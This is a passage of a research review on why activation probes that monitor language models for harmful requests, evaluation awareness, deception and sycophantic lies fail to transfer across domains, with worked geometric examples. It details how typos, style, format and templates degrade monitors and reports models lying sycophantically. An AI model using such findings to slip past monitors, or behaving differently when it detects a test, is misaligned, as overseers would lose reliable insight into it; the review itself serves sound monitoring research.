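Wang and colleagues also tested their probes on Dolly, a collection of harmless instructions. With BeaverTailsEval as the harmful training set, the probe on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model flagged 16.5% of HarmBench and 20.8% of Dolly. These rates imply an AUROC between 0.13 and 0.83 for separating the two. A shifted threshold can't be the whole explanation, because the probe ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost perfectly on the training collections and its ranking is at best mediocre here. The range is too wide to show whether the probe still tends to rank harmful prompts higher, does no better than chance, or tends to rank them lower.

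The results across models suggest a serious loss of performance. In 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a larger share of harmless Dolly prompts than of harmful HarmBench prompts. If the scores in both datasets follow bell curves of equal width, each pair of rates implies a single AUROC, and none of the 14 is above about 0.65. That assumption may be wrong, but Wang and colleagues could calculate the AUROC directly from the scores they already have.

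The experiment with swapped content has the same limitation. A probe could flag both the bomb prompt and the bread prompt and still give the bomb prompt a much higher score. Replacing the harmful content brought 8% to 37% of prompts below the threshold, while nearly all the originals scored above it, so content had some influence on the scores. The AUROC between the originals and their harmless versions would measure how much influence it had.

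*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measures both the ranking and the rate of flags for two probes, and finds both kinds of failure. The first probe ranked prompts well but had the wrong threshold. It separated harmful from harmless prompts in a benchmark with an AUROC of 0.933. With a threshold meant to give 1% false alarms on a general collection of instructions, it blocked 89 of 100 harmful prompts in the benchmark, but also 26% of the harmless ones. The second probe ranked prompts poorly, with an AUROC of only 0.643 there. It was much better at telling two collections of harmless text apart, with an AUROC of 0.866, so it seems to have learned more about where a text came from than about whether it was harmful.

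In an intermediate case, a monitor's overall ranking of prompts stays accurate, but it catches fewer malicious prompts at a strict threshold. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a probe for malicious prompts on 29 public datasets, then added about three ordinary typing errors to each test prompt, such as wrong letters or mistakes in punctuation or capitals. The AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.9925, but the share of malicious prompts caught at 1% false alarms fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. Resetting the threshold could not restore the detection rate, because the errors lowered the scores of malicious prompts more than they raised those of harmless ones.

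The loss arose largely because the probe read only the last token of the user's message, and several of the added errors were close to it. A typo rotated the activation at its own token by 43° to 56° on average, but about ten tokens later the effect was less than 15% as large. Changing a final question mark to a slash rotated the activation at the last token by 26°, while the average angle between two entirely different prompts was 35°. A small neural network reading the same token lost as much as the linear probe. Training on prompts with typing errors recovered about 70% of the loss.

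### Changing format and context separately

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) used a similar design and tested all four combinations of purpose and format. It studied probes for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers often train such probes on benchmark questions and real conversations, which differ in format as well as purpose. Devbunova had a language model rewrite real users' requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, and used opening lines from a dialogue benchmark as tests in a casual format. The probe read the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and its training data contained only benchmark questions and casual requests, the usual contrast. The table shows how often it classified each kind of prompt as a test.

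| Purpose | Benchmark format | Casual format |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 98.8% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary use | 94.5% | 0.0% |

The results differ greatly between columns but hardly at all between rows, so the probe had learned format. The cue was more specific than a formal tone, because rewriting the casual requests in a formal academic tone, without the benchmark layout, left the share classified as tests at about zero. Prompt length can't explain the result, because Devbunova had matched the prompt lengths in the two training sets.

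We can also use these rates to answer the question about ranking that the harmful-request results left open. The probe flagged none of the casual tests and 94.5% of the reformatted user requests. By the inequality above, the AUROC between those two sets is at most 0.055, so the probe ranks at least 94.5% of pairs in the wrong order.

When Devbunova trained a new probe on all four combinations, it classified only 7.2% of the reformatted requests as tests and recognised every casual test. The activations therefore contained a feature that separated the two purposes in both formats. However, the probe may have learned to recognise a dataset rather than purpose, because all the casual tests, in both training and testing, came from one dialogue dataset.

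Even when the format and the task stay the same, the wording of the training prompts affects what a probe learns. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six ways of announcing a test and six ways of announcing ordinary use, and put the same tasks inside each. Subtracting the average activation under one announcement from the average under the other gave a probe direction for each of the 36 pairs. Two directions built with the same pair of announcements but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions built with different pairs averaged 0.37.

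Collecting more tasks therefore only gives a more precise estimate of a direction that partly reflects one researcher's choice of words. Noël found that this choice could reverse a conclusion. Across four models, the correlation between size and the probe's score was 0.94 with one pair of announcements and −0.82 with another. The dataset used to score these probes also has a surface cue, because its tests are artificial multiple-choice questions and its other examples are real requests. A direction built to contain no information about evaluation still recovered a substantial part of the published scores.

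### Deception probes under changes of style

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) describes a similar failure in deception probes and a remedy. The study covers Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and eight changes of style. The probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on unaltered text, but their performance collapsed when the style changed. Probes trained on text in varied styles had average AUROCs of 0.979 to 0.983 on styles absent from their training data.

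The ranking itself therefore recovered, which shows that the activations still contained information about deception after the style changed, so a loss of that information cannot explain the original failure. A probe can find this information in an unfamiliar style if style was not a useful cue in its training data. The remedy worked on both the 4-billion- and 27-billion-parameter models, so *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* attributes the apparently worse performance of probes on larger models to narrow training data. However, a new kind of deception is a larger change than a new style, and the ranking can even reverse between deception datasets.

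*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* also tested two simple accounts of what the probes detect. One is that deception corresponds to a single direction in the activations. Researchers can test this by reducing each activation to its position along $k$ directions, training a probe on those $k$ numbers and seeing how large $k$ has to be for the probe to work well. With $k=1$, the AUROC was only 0.61 to 0.80, and the signal returned when $k$ was five or more. The paper therefore rejects the single-direction account and concludes that the signal is spread over many weak features.

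Every linear probe scores activations along one direction, and the linear probes in this study separated honest from deceptive text almost perfectly when the text was unaltered. So there is a single direction that separates the two in the training data. The result on rewritten text counts against the stronger claim that one dominant component of the activations carries the whole signal. If many weak features contribute, a probe can combine them in various ways that fit the training data equally well, and some of those combinations will also depend on style.

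The other account is that the probes detect uncertainty. A model may be less sure of its next word when it states a falsehood, and a probe could pick that up without detecting deception. The usual measure of this uncertainty is entropy:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the model assigns to token $i$ coming next. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. The signal's correlation with entropy reached 0.454 in absolute value, but removing the part of the signal that entropy could predict changed AUROC by at most 0.004. Detection therefore did not depend on entropy, though this test does not rule out other cues, such as length or phrasing.

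### When rewriting weakens the signal itself

In the results above, training on more varied text recovered much of the performance the probes had lost. But some rewriting may weaken the signal the probes rely on. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) altered true and false statements with typos, stray punctuation, unusual word order, negation or translation into French and Spanish, then trained new probes on each altered version instead of reusing the old ones. A drop in AUROC in this design can't come from a mismatch between training and test data, so it suggests that the alterations made true and false statements less separable in the activations.

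Haller and colleagues found such drops in most of their ten models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC on simple statements was at least 0.96 before any changes, and it fell as typos and changes to punctuation and word order made the text less probable to the model. Translation weakened the signal further without making the text less probable. The models also answered less reliably when asked whether the altered statements were true. At least part of the loss therefore seems to come from the models' difficulty in judging the text, and a better probe could not recover all of it.

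Negation was the exception, because new neural-network probes did about as well on negated statements as on the originals. This helps explain why Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed on negated statements. The activations still separated true from false, but the probes had learned a rule that did not work for negation. Haller and colleagues note that the harsher changes are less informative about monitors in ordinary use, because users rarely write with heavy punctuation noise.

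A probe can still perform well after milder rewording. *The Confidence Manifold* reports that a probe for correct answers had an AUROC of 0.926 on reworded answers to new questions, about 7% lower than without these changes. The rewording only added openings such as "Simply put" to the answers. This rules out the exact opening words as the probe's main cue, but the answers still shared most of their style.

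### Perfect transfer through a shared template

Surface cues can also make transfer look better than it is. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained probes to detect when Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct lied about geography, science or history, with 12 facts from each subject. Every probe had an AUROC of 1.000 on the two subjects it was not trained on. In a transfer matrix, these probes would appear to work across domains.

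But every lie followed an instruction that began by proposing a fiction game, while every honest answer followed a short, direct question. A probe that detected the fiction game, or just the longer prompt, would also have scored 1.000 in every cell. Nyoma acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template. Changing the subject of the lies could not rule this out, because the template stayed the same.

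Another experiment in *Rift* also changed the template, using a bluffing game in which the model had to make the user believe something false. Probes trained on one game were tested on lies from the other. To compare models whose activations have different sizes, Nyoma replaced each activation with its cosine similarities to the activations of 48 fixed prompts. The average AUROC was 0.873 when training and test lies came from the same model and 0.821 when they came from different ones. The probes therefore picked up on something besides the wording of a single game. But both games instruct the model to deceive, so a probe could be detecting that instruction instead of the lie.

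Prompt length is also hard to rule out. When testing transfer between models, Nyoma padded the honest prompts with filler until they were as long as the deceptive ones. Transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 remained good, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90, but the AUROC for transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. Phi-3's activations were unusually sensitive to the filler, so this reversal could mean either that the probe had relied on length or that the padding had introduced a new difference between honest and deceptive prompts.

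## The geometry of directions that transfer and directions that do not

A linear probe scores every activation along a single direction. In a new domain, it ranks the two classes in the same order if they still differ in the same way along that direction, and in the reverse order if they differ in the opposite way. Ordinary training can choose a direction that works badly in other domains, as a two-dimensional example shows.

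### A worked example

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers and the probe has to detect false statements. The first is a general feature that is higher on average for false statements than for true ones in every domain. The second is a surface cue whose relation to the label changes from domain to domain. Within each class, the two numbers vary independently around their averages, each with a standard deviation of 1.

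Let $\delta$ be the average activation for false statements minus the average for true ones. In the source domain, $\delta=(1,3)$, so the cue separates the classes three times as widely as the general feature does. In target A, $\delta=(1,-1)$, so the cue separates them in the opposite direction. In target B, $\delta=(1,0)$, so the cue does not separate the class averages.

When the noise is the same in every direction, the best probe has weights proportional to $\delta$. Training on plenty of source data therefore gives $w=(1,3)$. To find its AUROC in some domain, draw one false and one true statement and subtract the second score from the first. The average of this difference is $w\cdot\delta$. Each score has variance $\lVert w\rVert^2$, so the difference has variance $2\lVert w\rVert^2$. If the noise follows a bell curve, the chance that the false statement scores higher is

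$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\delta}{\sqrt{2}\,\lVert w\rVert}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. Here $\lVert w\rVert=\sqrt{10}$, so the denominator is $\sqrt{20}\approx 4.47$. In the source, $w\cdot\delta=1+9=10$, and the AUROC is $\Phi(2.236)=0.987$. In target A, $w\cdot\delta=1-3=-2$, which gives $\Phi(-0.447)=0.327$. In target B, $w\cdot\delta=1$, which gives $\Phi(0.224)=0.588$.

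| Probe | Weights | Source | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the source | (1, 3) | 0.987 | 0.327 | 0.588 |
| General feature only | (1, 0) | 0.760 | 0.760 | 0.760 |
| Trained on the source and A | (1, 0.5) | 0.943 | 0.624 | 0.736 |

The probe in the second row is better on both targets, but training on the source would not find it because it is much worse there. The source data show that the second feature is stronger, but give no sign that only the first is general.

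The last row mixes equal amounts of data from the source and target A, with both domains centred on the same point. The average class difference is $(1,1)$. Within each class, the cue's mean differs between the two domains, which raises its variance from 1 to 2. When features are uncorrelated, Fisher's linear discriminant, a standard alternative to logistic regression, weights each feature by its class difference divided by its within-class variance. That gives $(1, 0.5)$, and logistic regression gives almost the same direction. The probe still puts some weight on the cue because the cue helps more in the source than it hurts in A. But the probe's AUROC on target B rises from 0.588 to 0.736, even though the training data included nothing from B.

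*How are linear representations learned?* (2026) proves a result of the same form for a probe trained to tell red squares from red circles and then tested on blue ones. For a fixed distance between blue squares and blue circles, their separation along the probe's direction grows with the alignment between the red and blue class differences. An alignment of 1 gives full transfer, 0 gives none, and a negative value reverses the ranking.

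### Reversed rankings in real activations

Negated statements are much like target A. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had AUROCs close to 0, meaning they ranked the false statement above the true one in nearly every pair. Probes from the middle layers ranked the negated statements correctly.

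To explain this, Poulis and colleagues measured two directions defined in *Truth is Universal*. The general direction separates true statements from false ones whether or not they contain "not", while the other separates them in affirmative statements and reverses in negated ones. At layer 7, the direction that reverses accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general one for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, and in the middle layers the general direction accounted for more. A probe from an early layer therefore relies mostly on a feature that changes sign under negation. Text probability, which reversed in the same way in Marks and Tegmark's data, may be one such feature.

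The general direction was present but weaker at layer 7. This matches the source domain of the worked example, where the general feature exists but training gives it little weight. Two studies of the same model can therefore produce different transfer results only because they read different layers.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) reports a reversal in a different task, distinguishing human-written from AI-written German texts. Probes trained on newspaper articles had a median AUROC of about 0.97 on newspaper articles, but median AUROCs of only 0.34 to 0.37 on short chat messages. (Laubrock gives the results as d′, which equals $\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})$.) The directions for news and chats had a cosine similarity of about −0.2. Evidently, properties that indicate AI writing in a newspaper can indicate human writing in a chat.

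The sign was correct when probes were trained on chats and tested on the newspaper articles, with AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.73. The worked example can't produce this asymmetry, because there $w$ equals the source's $\delta$, and the product of two domains' differences is the same whichever domain comes first. One possible explanation is that real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, in a pattern that differs between domains. Chance may also have contributed, because the newspaper set has only 103 segments from 14 articles.

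Fine-tuning a language model can produce the same reversal. Laubrock fine-tuned one on data that included 2,000 correctly labelled judgements about who had written a news text. The model's answers then improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but became inverted on the chats. Across the chats, its answers followed the scores of a linear probe trained on news, so the whole network had learned the same narrow rule as the probe.

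### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested transfer across a wider range of truths and lies. They mainly used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and their probes were logistic regressions on layer-33 activations, averaged over the tokens of the model's reply.

Five of their datasets cover different kinds of truth:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
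- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical, such as the rule that implications can be chained
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
- ethical, in which the reply judges whether an action is wrong.

Another language model wrote the statements for every set except the ethical one. It made some false versions by adding "not" and others by changing a number or substituting a wrong detail, so that no single change of wording would reveal the label.

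The sixth dataset contains sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. Ying and colleagues first asked the model multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics. They then repeated each question with a short biography presenting the user as an expert who favoured a particular answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the reply as a lie. Each lie has an honest counterpart with the same question and biography, in which the user favours the model's original answer. The two texts differ only in the user's preferred answer and the model's reply.

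In the seventh dataset, the user asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. Only a false statement does what the user asked for, so Ying and colleagues label the true statements as lies. They wanted to find out whether a probe detects literal falsehood or a departure from what the user expects. They also used three existing datasets in which the model deceives in pursuit of a goal.

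| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Each dataset | The same dataset | Above 0.95 |
| Definitional truth | Empirical truth | 0.99 |
| The five kinds of truth | The two new lying sets | About 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lies | Definitional truth | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lies | The five kinds of truth | About 0.28 |

Monitors trained on one of the five kinds of truth worked well on the others, even though geometry and the plot of a novel have little in common. On the two new lying datasets, the monitors performed close to chance.

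The AUROC of 0.28 depends on which statements are labelled as lies. The expectation-inverted set labels true statements as lies, so a probe that learned only to detect factual truth from it would score true statements as lies everywhere, and its AUROC on ordinary facts would be near 0. Swapping the labels turns 0.28 into 0.72, which is moderately good transfer, so this probe seems to have learned something related to factual truth, but with the sign reversed. Probes trained on ordinary facts do badly on the expectation-inverted set with either labelling, since swapping the labels would only turn 0.55 into 0.45.

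Changing the instruction alone can change the direction a probe learns. Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before their statements and trained new probes. For simple facts, the new directions were almost at right angles to those learned from the bare statements, and at some layers the old probes did much worse on the new prompts. Part of the drop in performance on expectation-inverted lies may therefore come from a change of instruction rather than a difference between kinds of falsehood.

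Another possible explanation for the sycophancy result is that the model changed its mind, so its new answer was not a lie. An unsure model has some reason to switch when a professor of physics favours a different answer, and the model did switch more often when it was less confident. Ying and colleagues tried to exclude such cases by keeping only questions on which the model had been confident, or only those it had first answered correctly, and the probes failed with either filter. A change of mind is therefore less likely to be the whole explanation, although a confident model can still defer to an expert.

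### General and specific directions in the same activations

A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one of them, so a direction that works broadly must exist, even though training on a single dataset often misses it. Ying and colleagues therefore argue that poor transfer does not show that a model represents each kind of truth separately.

Under the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis, activations contain many directions related to truth. Some work in every domain, some in several, and some in only one. Training a probe on one domain produces a mixture of these directions, and the probe's transfer depends on how much of the mixture is general. In the worked example, $(1,0)$ is fully general, $(0,1)$ is specific to the source domain, and the trained probe $(1,3)$ combines them.

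To isolate the general directions, Ying and colleagues remove them one after another. They train a probe on all domains and scale its direction to a unit vector $v$. They then subtract from every activation its component along $v$:

$$h' = h-(v^\top h)\,v$$

A new probe can't use $v$, because the altered activations $h'$ all have a value of zero along it. Training on $h'$ therefore yields a second direction at right angles to $v$, and repeating the procedure yields more. The first direction was between 85% and 100% accurate, depending on the domain. The next four also worked across domains, so the activations contain general information about truth along more than one direction.

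The second stage starts from activations that no longer contain these directions. Ying and colleagues also removed directions that several domains shared, then trained probes on one domain at a time. Most of these probes were accurate in their own domain and close to chance in the others.

These leftover directions are specific, but they may have little to do with truth. In the worked example, the procedure would remove $(1,0)$ and then find the surface cue $(0,1)$, which has an AUROC of 0.983 in the source, 0.240 in target A and exactly 0.5 in target B. Testing on new examples from the same dataset wouldn't expose the problem, because those examples contain the same cue. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their machine-written statements may have such spurious features.

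They looked for partly shared directions with a different method, LEACE, which alters activations so that no linear probe can recover a chosen label. After erasing one kind of truth, they trained new probes on the other kinds. Each new probe still worked in its own domain but failed on the erased one. It transferred to some of the remaining domains but not others, and which ones depended on the kind of truth they had erased. If all transfer depended on one universal direction, erasing it should have damaged transfer between every pair of domains in the same way.

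Ying and colleagues then estimated how much each group of domains shares. The estimates were largest for groups of three to six domains, and smaller for a direction common to all domains or confined to one. These estimates are weaker evidence than the erasure experiment because they assume that a shared direction can only help transfer. They cannot represent a feature that reverses between domains, as the feature in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B does.

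A final experiment asked whether the model uses any of these directions when it answers. Researchers can test this by steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the model's internal states while it runs. Ying and colleagues did this at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they compared the probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. They measured the change in

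$$\log P(\text{correct})-\log P(\text{wrong})$$

Steering along the specific directions raised this quantity by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Most specific directions helped by making the wrong answer less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, especially the wrong one.

These effects are small. A change of 0.05 makes the correct answer about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one, and a change of −0.07 makes it about 7% less likely. The test favoured the specific directions, since most of them came from factual datasets and all the questions were factual. The general direction also had to fit the sycophancy data, and the direction specific to sycophancy lowered the measure more than the general one. Still, the experiment gives no sign that the general direction helps the model answer correctly. A monitor can read a feature that has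 little influence on the model's output, so a direction that is useful for detection may not be useful for control.

### Why plain cosine misses some good matches

The plain cosine between two probes' directions is only a rough guide to transfer, as Azizian and colleagues' correlation of 0.59 showed. It treats all dimensions alike, although activations vary a lot in some and hardly at all in others.

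In target B of the worked example, the best probe is $(1,0)$, and its cosine with the source probe $(1,3)$ is 0.32. The source probe does badly because it adds three times the cue's value to the score, and the cue is pure noise in target B. If the cue's standard deviation there were 0.1 instead of 1, both probes and their cosine would stay the same, but the cue would add much less noise to the score. The source probe's AUROC would rise from 0.588 to 0.751, close to the best possible value of 0.760.

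Ying and colleagues therefore use the Mahalanobis cosine, which takes account of how the test data vary:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_A}\;\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\,w_B}}$$

Here $w_A$ is the source probe, $w_B$ is a probe trained on the target domain, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the target activations, which describes how much each dimension varies and how they vary together. This cosine is 0.35 in the first version of target B and 0.97 in the second. Real activations contain many dimensions that barely vary. In the data of Ying and colleagues, for example, the activations had 8,192 dimensions but an effective dimensionality below 100.

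Across pairs of datasets, a linear fit on the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC ($R^2=0.98$), compared with 56% for the plain cosine. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, repeated the analysis on three models, several layers and 24 datasets, which also covered tasks such as guessing a writer's gender and classifying reviews. $R^2$ for the Mahalanobis cosine was at least 0.93 in every setting, while for the plain cosine it fell as low as 0.06.

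### What the Mahalanobis cosine measures

The formula becomes less mysterious when we look at the scores that the two probes produce. On a target activation $h$, the scores are $s_A=w_A^\top h+b_A$ and $s_B=w_B^\top h+b_B$. The constants don't affect how scores vary, so

$$\operatorname{Cov}(s_A,s_B)=w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_B,\qquad \operatorname{Var}(s_A)=w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_A$$

and likewise for $s_B$. Substituting these into the Mahalanobis cosine gives

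$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(s_A,s_B)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(s_A)\operatorname{Var}(s_B)}}$$

This is the ordinary correlation between the two probes' scores on the target data. It equals 1 when both probes put the examples in the same order with the same relative spacing, even if their weights are quite different.

The close fit to AUROC is then much less surprising. A good target probe scores nearly all positive examples high and nearly all negative ones low, so its scores are almost a copy of the labels. Correlating the source probe's scores with the target probe's is therefore almost the same as correlating them with the labels, and AUROC also measures how well the source probe's scores agree with the labels.

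Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte's proof makes this precise. Let $s$ be the distance between the two class averages along the source probe, divided by the spread within each class. For bell-shaped scores, AUROC is $\Phi(s/\sqrt{2})$, which is the formula from the worked example without the assumption of equal noise. When the two classes are equally common and the target probe separates them very widely, the Mahalanobis cosine approaches

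$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{4+s^2}}$$

This is exactly the correlation between the source probe's score and a label with two equally common values. AUROC and this correlation both rise with $s$ and level off at the ends in a similar way, so plotting AUROC against the correlation gives nearly a straight line, with a slope of $1/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about 0.56, in the middle. By these formulas, an AUROC of 0.99 corresponds to a correlation of 0.85, an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.09, and an AUROC of 0.28 to −0.38.

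The relation depends on the reference probe. Replacing the logistic regression for the target with the difference between class averages lowered $R^2$ from 0.98 to 0.79. In simulations, the line also changed slope when one class was much rarer than the other, as attacks and lies are in ordinary use.

A more basic limit is that the calculation needs $w_B$, a probe trained on labelled examples from the target domain. Unlabelled examples are enough to estimate $\Sigma$, but not to determine which side of the source probe's direction is the false one. Anyone with labelled target data can measure the source probe's AUROC directly. The Mahalanobis cosine therefore explains why transfer succeeded or failed in a domain that researchers have already studied, but operators can't use it to predict whether a probe will transfer to a new one. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte suggest that finding a target direction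 without labels might remove this limit, but they haven't tested the idea.

Two probes with a low plain cosine may still give strongly correlated scores, as in the second version of target B. This is another reason not to treat Azizian and colleagues' probe directions as unrelated. It doesn't affect their low transfer scores, which Azizian and colleagues measured directly.

### Post-training can move one kind of lie away from the others

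The directions also depend on the model's training. A base model has learned only to continue text. Post-training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions and responds to users' preferences. Ying and colleagues trained probes on ordinary true and false statements in the base and post-trained versions of several Llama models, then tested the probes on sycophantic lies.

| Model | Base version | Chat version |
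|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Llama 8B | 0.74 | 0.59 |

The directions for sycophantic lies and for other falsehoods were also less similar in the chat versions. Ying and colleagues suggest that this separation may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models, but they did not test for a causal link.

Each model had its own newly trained probes, so outdated probe weights can't explain the drop. Duan found a different problem, where new probes recovered most of what frozen ones had lost after fine-tuning. Here, an operator could retrain a probe on the same factual statements after every update to the monitored model, see an excellent score on those statements, and not notice that the probe had become much worse at detecting sycophantic lies.

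The evidence for this effect has some weaknesses. In the Qwen models, the drop appeared only when Ying and colleagues used a much stronger penalty on large weights, so it depends partly on how they fitted the probes. The base models' scores were also already below 0.75, which is too low for a useful monitor. Because a sycophantic lie is defined as a change in a particular model's answer, the base and chat versions may not have been tested on the same examples.

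Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, found better transfer between sycophancy and falsehood than Ying and colleagues did. Probes trained on sycophancy prompts had AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.85 on plain true and false statements in three models, and 0.61 in the fourth and smallest model. Pandey attributes the difference between the two studies to the probes, arguing that an ordinary probe picks up features specific to its task, while the difference between class averages keeps mainly what the tasks share.

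The difference in what the labels record may matter more. Pandey's prompts state a user's belief and ask whether it is correct, and the label records whether the user is wrong. The probe reads the last token of the prompt, before the model has agreed or disagreed, so it detects a false claim by the user, which is close to detecting a false statement. Ying and colleagues' label records whether the model gave up its own answer. A model could represent the user's mistake in the first setting and still have no common signal for its own lies in the second.

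Pandey also trained two chat models to be less sycophantic and measured transfer again:

| Model | Sycophantic answers | Transfer AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 28% → 2% | 0.844 → 0.836 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 52% → 28% | 0.674 → 0.648 |

Transfer hardly changed even though the models' behaviour changed a great deal, so training against a behaviour doesn't always move the direction that a probe reads. But each model was trained on only 1,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with small updates to some of the attention weights. The results are therefore weak evidence about full post-training, which uses far more data and can change every weight.

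## Comparing kinds of internal signal

A linear probe on raw activations can learn any direction, including one that tracks a surface cue. Other monitors use different inputs, such as the activity of single neurons, attention patterns, output probabilities, sparse autoencoder features, or similarities to a fixed set of examples. If one of these inputs carried less domain-specific information, monitors built on it should transfer better. The hallucination neurons described earlier transferred poorly, but we can't tell from that result whether another kind of input would have done better on the same data. Several studies make this comparison for the other kinds of input.

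### Hidden states, attention and output probabilities

*CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) compared three groups of features in six models that handle both English and Arabic. The models answered questions from TruthfulQA, an English dataset about common misconceptions, and from an Arabic translation of it. They also answered questions from HalluScore, a separate Arabic dataset that adds topics such as religion and Arab culture. GPT-4o labelled each answer right or wrong and agreed with a human annotator on 91% of a sample.

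The study's first group, called hidden-state features, measures how much a token's activation changes between one layer and the layer two above it, using cosine similarity and a distance between distributions. It does not include the raw activations. Averaging these measures over tokens leaves about 30 numbers per answer for a model with 32 layers. The second group applies the same measures to attention patterns, which record how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. The third group summarises the output probabilities, for example by counting how often the model gave its top choice a probability below 10%.

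A small neural network learned to predict which answers were wrong from each group alone and from all three together. The AUROCs below are averages over the six models and, for transfers, over both directions.

| Change between training and test | Hidden-state | Attention | Probability | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.684 | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.715 |
| Another Arabic dataset | 0.647 | 0.585 | 0.606 | 0.687 |
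| Another language | 0.556 | 0.611 | 0.578 | 0.605 |
| Another language and dataset | 0.560 | 0.581 | 0.542 | 0.619 |

Hidden-state features had the highest average of the three groups when the language stayed the same, but not when it changed. Across languages, the network did better without them, averaging 0.637 with only attention and probability features. Much of this reversal comes from Silma, a model optimised for Arabic, on which transfer from English to Arabic gave an AUROC of 0.324 for hidden-state features and 0.707 for attention. Without Silma, the cross-language averages are nearly equal, at 0.592 and 0.599.

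No group of features was best in every case. On the model Aya, probability features had the highest AUROC of the three groups on HalluScore (0.819) after training on the Arabic version of TruthfulQA, but the lowest (0.438) after training on the English version.

Individual results like these are noisy because the models got very few HalluScore questions right. The published scores imply that Aya answered 12 of the 206 test questions correctly and Phi-4-mini answered 9. For Phi-4-mini, a detector trained on the Arabic TruthfulQA did better on HalluScore (0.718) than one trained on HalluScore itself (0.570). Alansari and colleagues suggest that TruthfulQA gives a cleaner training signal, but the HalluScore detector probably also had few correct answers to learn from, which may help explain the gap.

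The cross-language results also depended on rescaling every feature separately in each language, which Alansari and colleagues did because output probabilities are systematically lower in Arabic. An operator could do the same with unlabelled answers, but would need to collect them first.

These hidden-state features measure how much an activation changes, but not which way it points, so the network had no probe direction to learn. It still lost most of its signal when the language changed. So although mismatched directions can explain why linear probes fail, avoiding directions doesn't solve the problem.

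### How much of a probe's signal is output confidence

Anyone who can see a model's output probabilities can measure its confidence without a probe. A probe on raw activations may partly recover the same information. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) measured this overlap for probes that predict a model's loss at each token. The loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

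Carmichael computed the rank correlation between the probe's score and the loss, then recomputed it after removing from both the variation that the model's highest output probability and the length of the activation vector could predict. On the smallest GPT-2 model, the correlation fell from 0.514 to 0.289. Across 14 models, the average fall was 60.3%, with a range from 43.8% to 75.8%.

More than half of the signal in these probes therefore reflected the model's confidence rather than correctness. This matters for transfer because a probe that mostly measures confidence will miss errors in any domain where the model is confidently wrong.

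The 60.3% figure shouldn't be applied to monitors in general. Loss is calculated from the output probabilities, and a model that gives one token a probability of 99% will nearly always have a low loss, so a large overlap is expected. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* showed with an entropy test that the overlap can be tiny for deception.

The correlation that remains after this correction varies greatly between models. The Pythia models share their training data and most of their training method, but the corrected correlation was between 0.21 and 0.38 in six of the eight sizes and about 0.105 in the other two (410 million and 1.4 billion parameters). Using another layer or a more flexible probe did not raise those two to the level of the rest. The 1.4-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.314 early in training but lost most of it later, while its predictions kept improving.

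Carmichael attributes the loss to architecture because these two sizes both have 24 layers and 16 attention heads, a combination no other size has. The evidence is weak. Eight sizes form 28 pairs, and two of those pairs match on both numbers, so the two lowest scores would fall on a matching pair 7% of the time by chance. Training clearly matters too. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers and heads and the same activation size, but their corrected correlations were 0.313 and 0.093.

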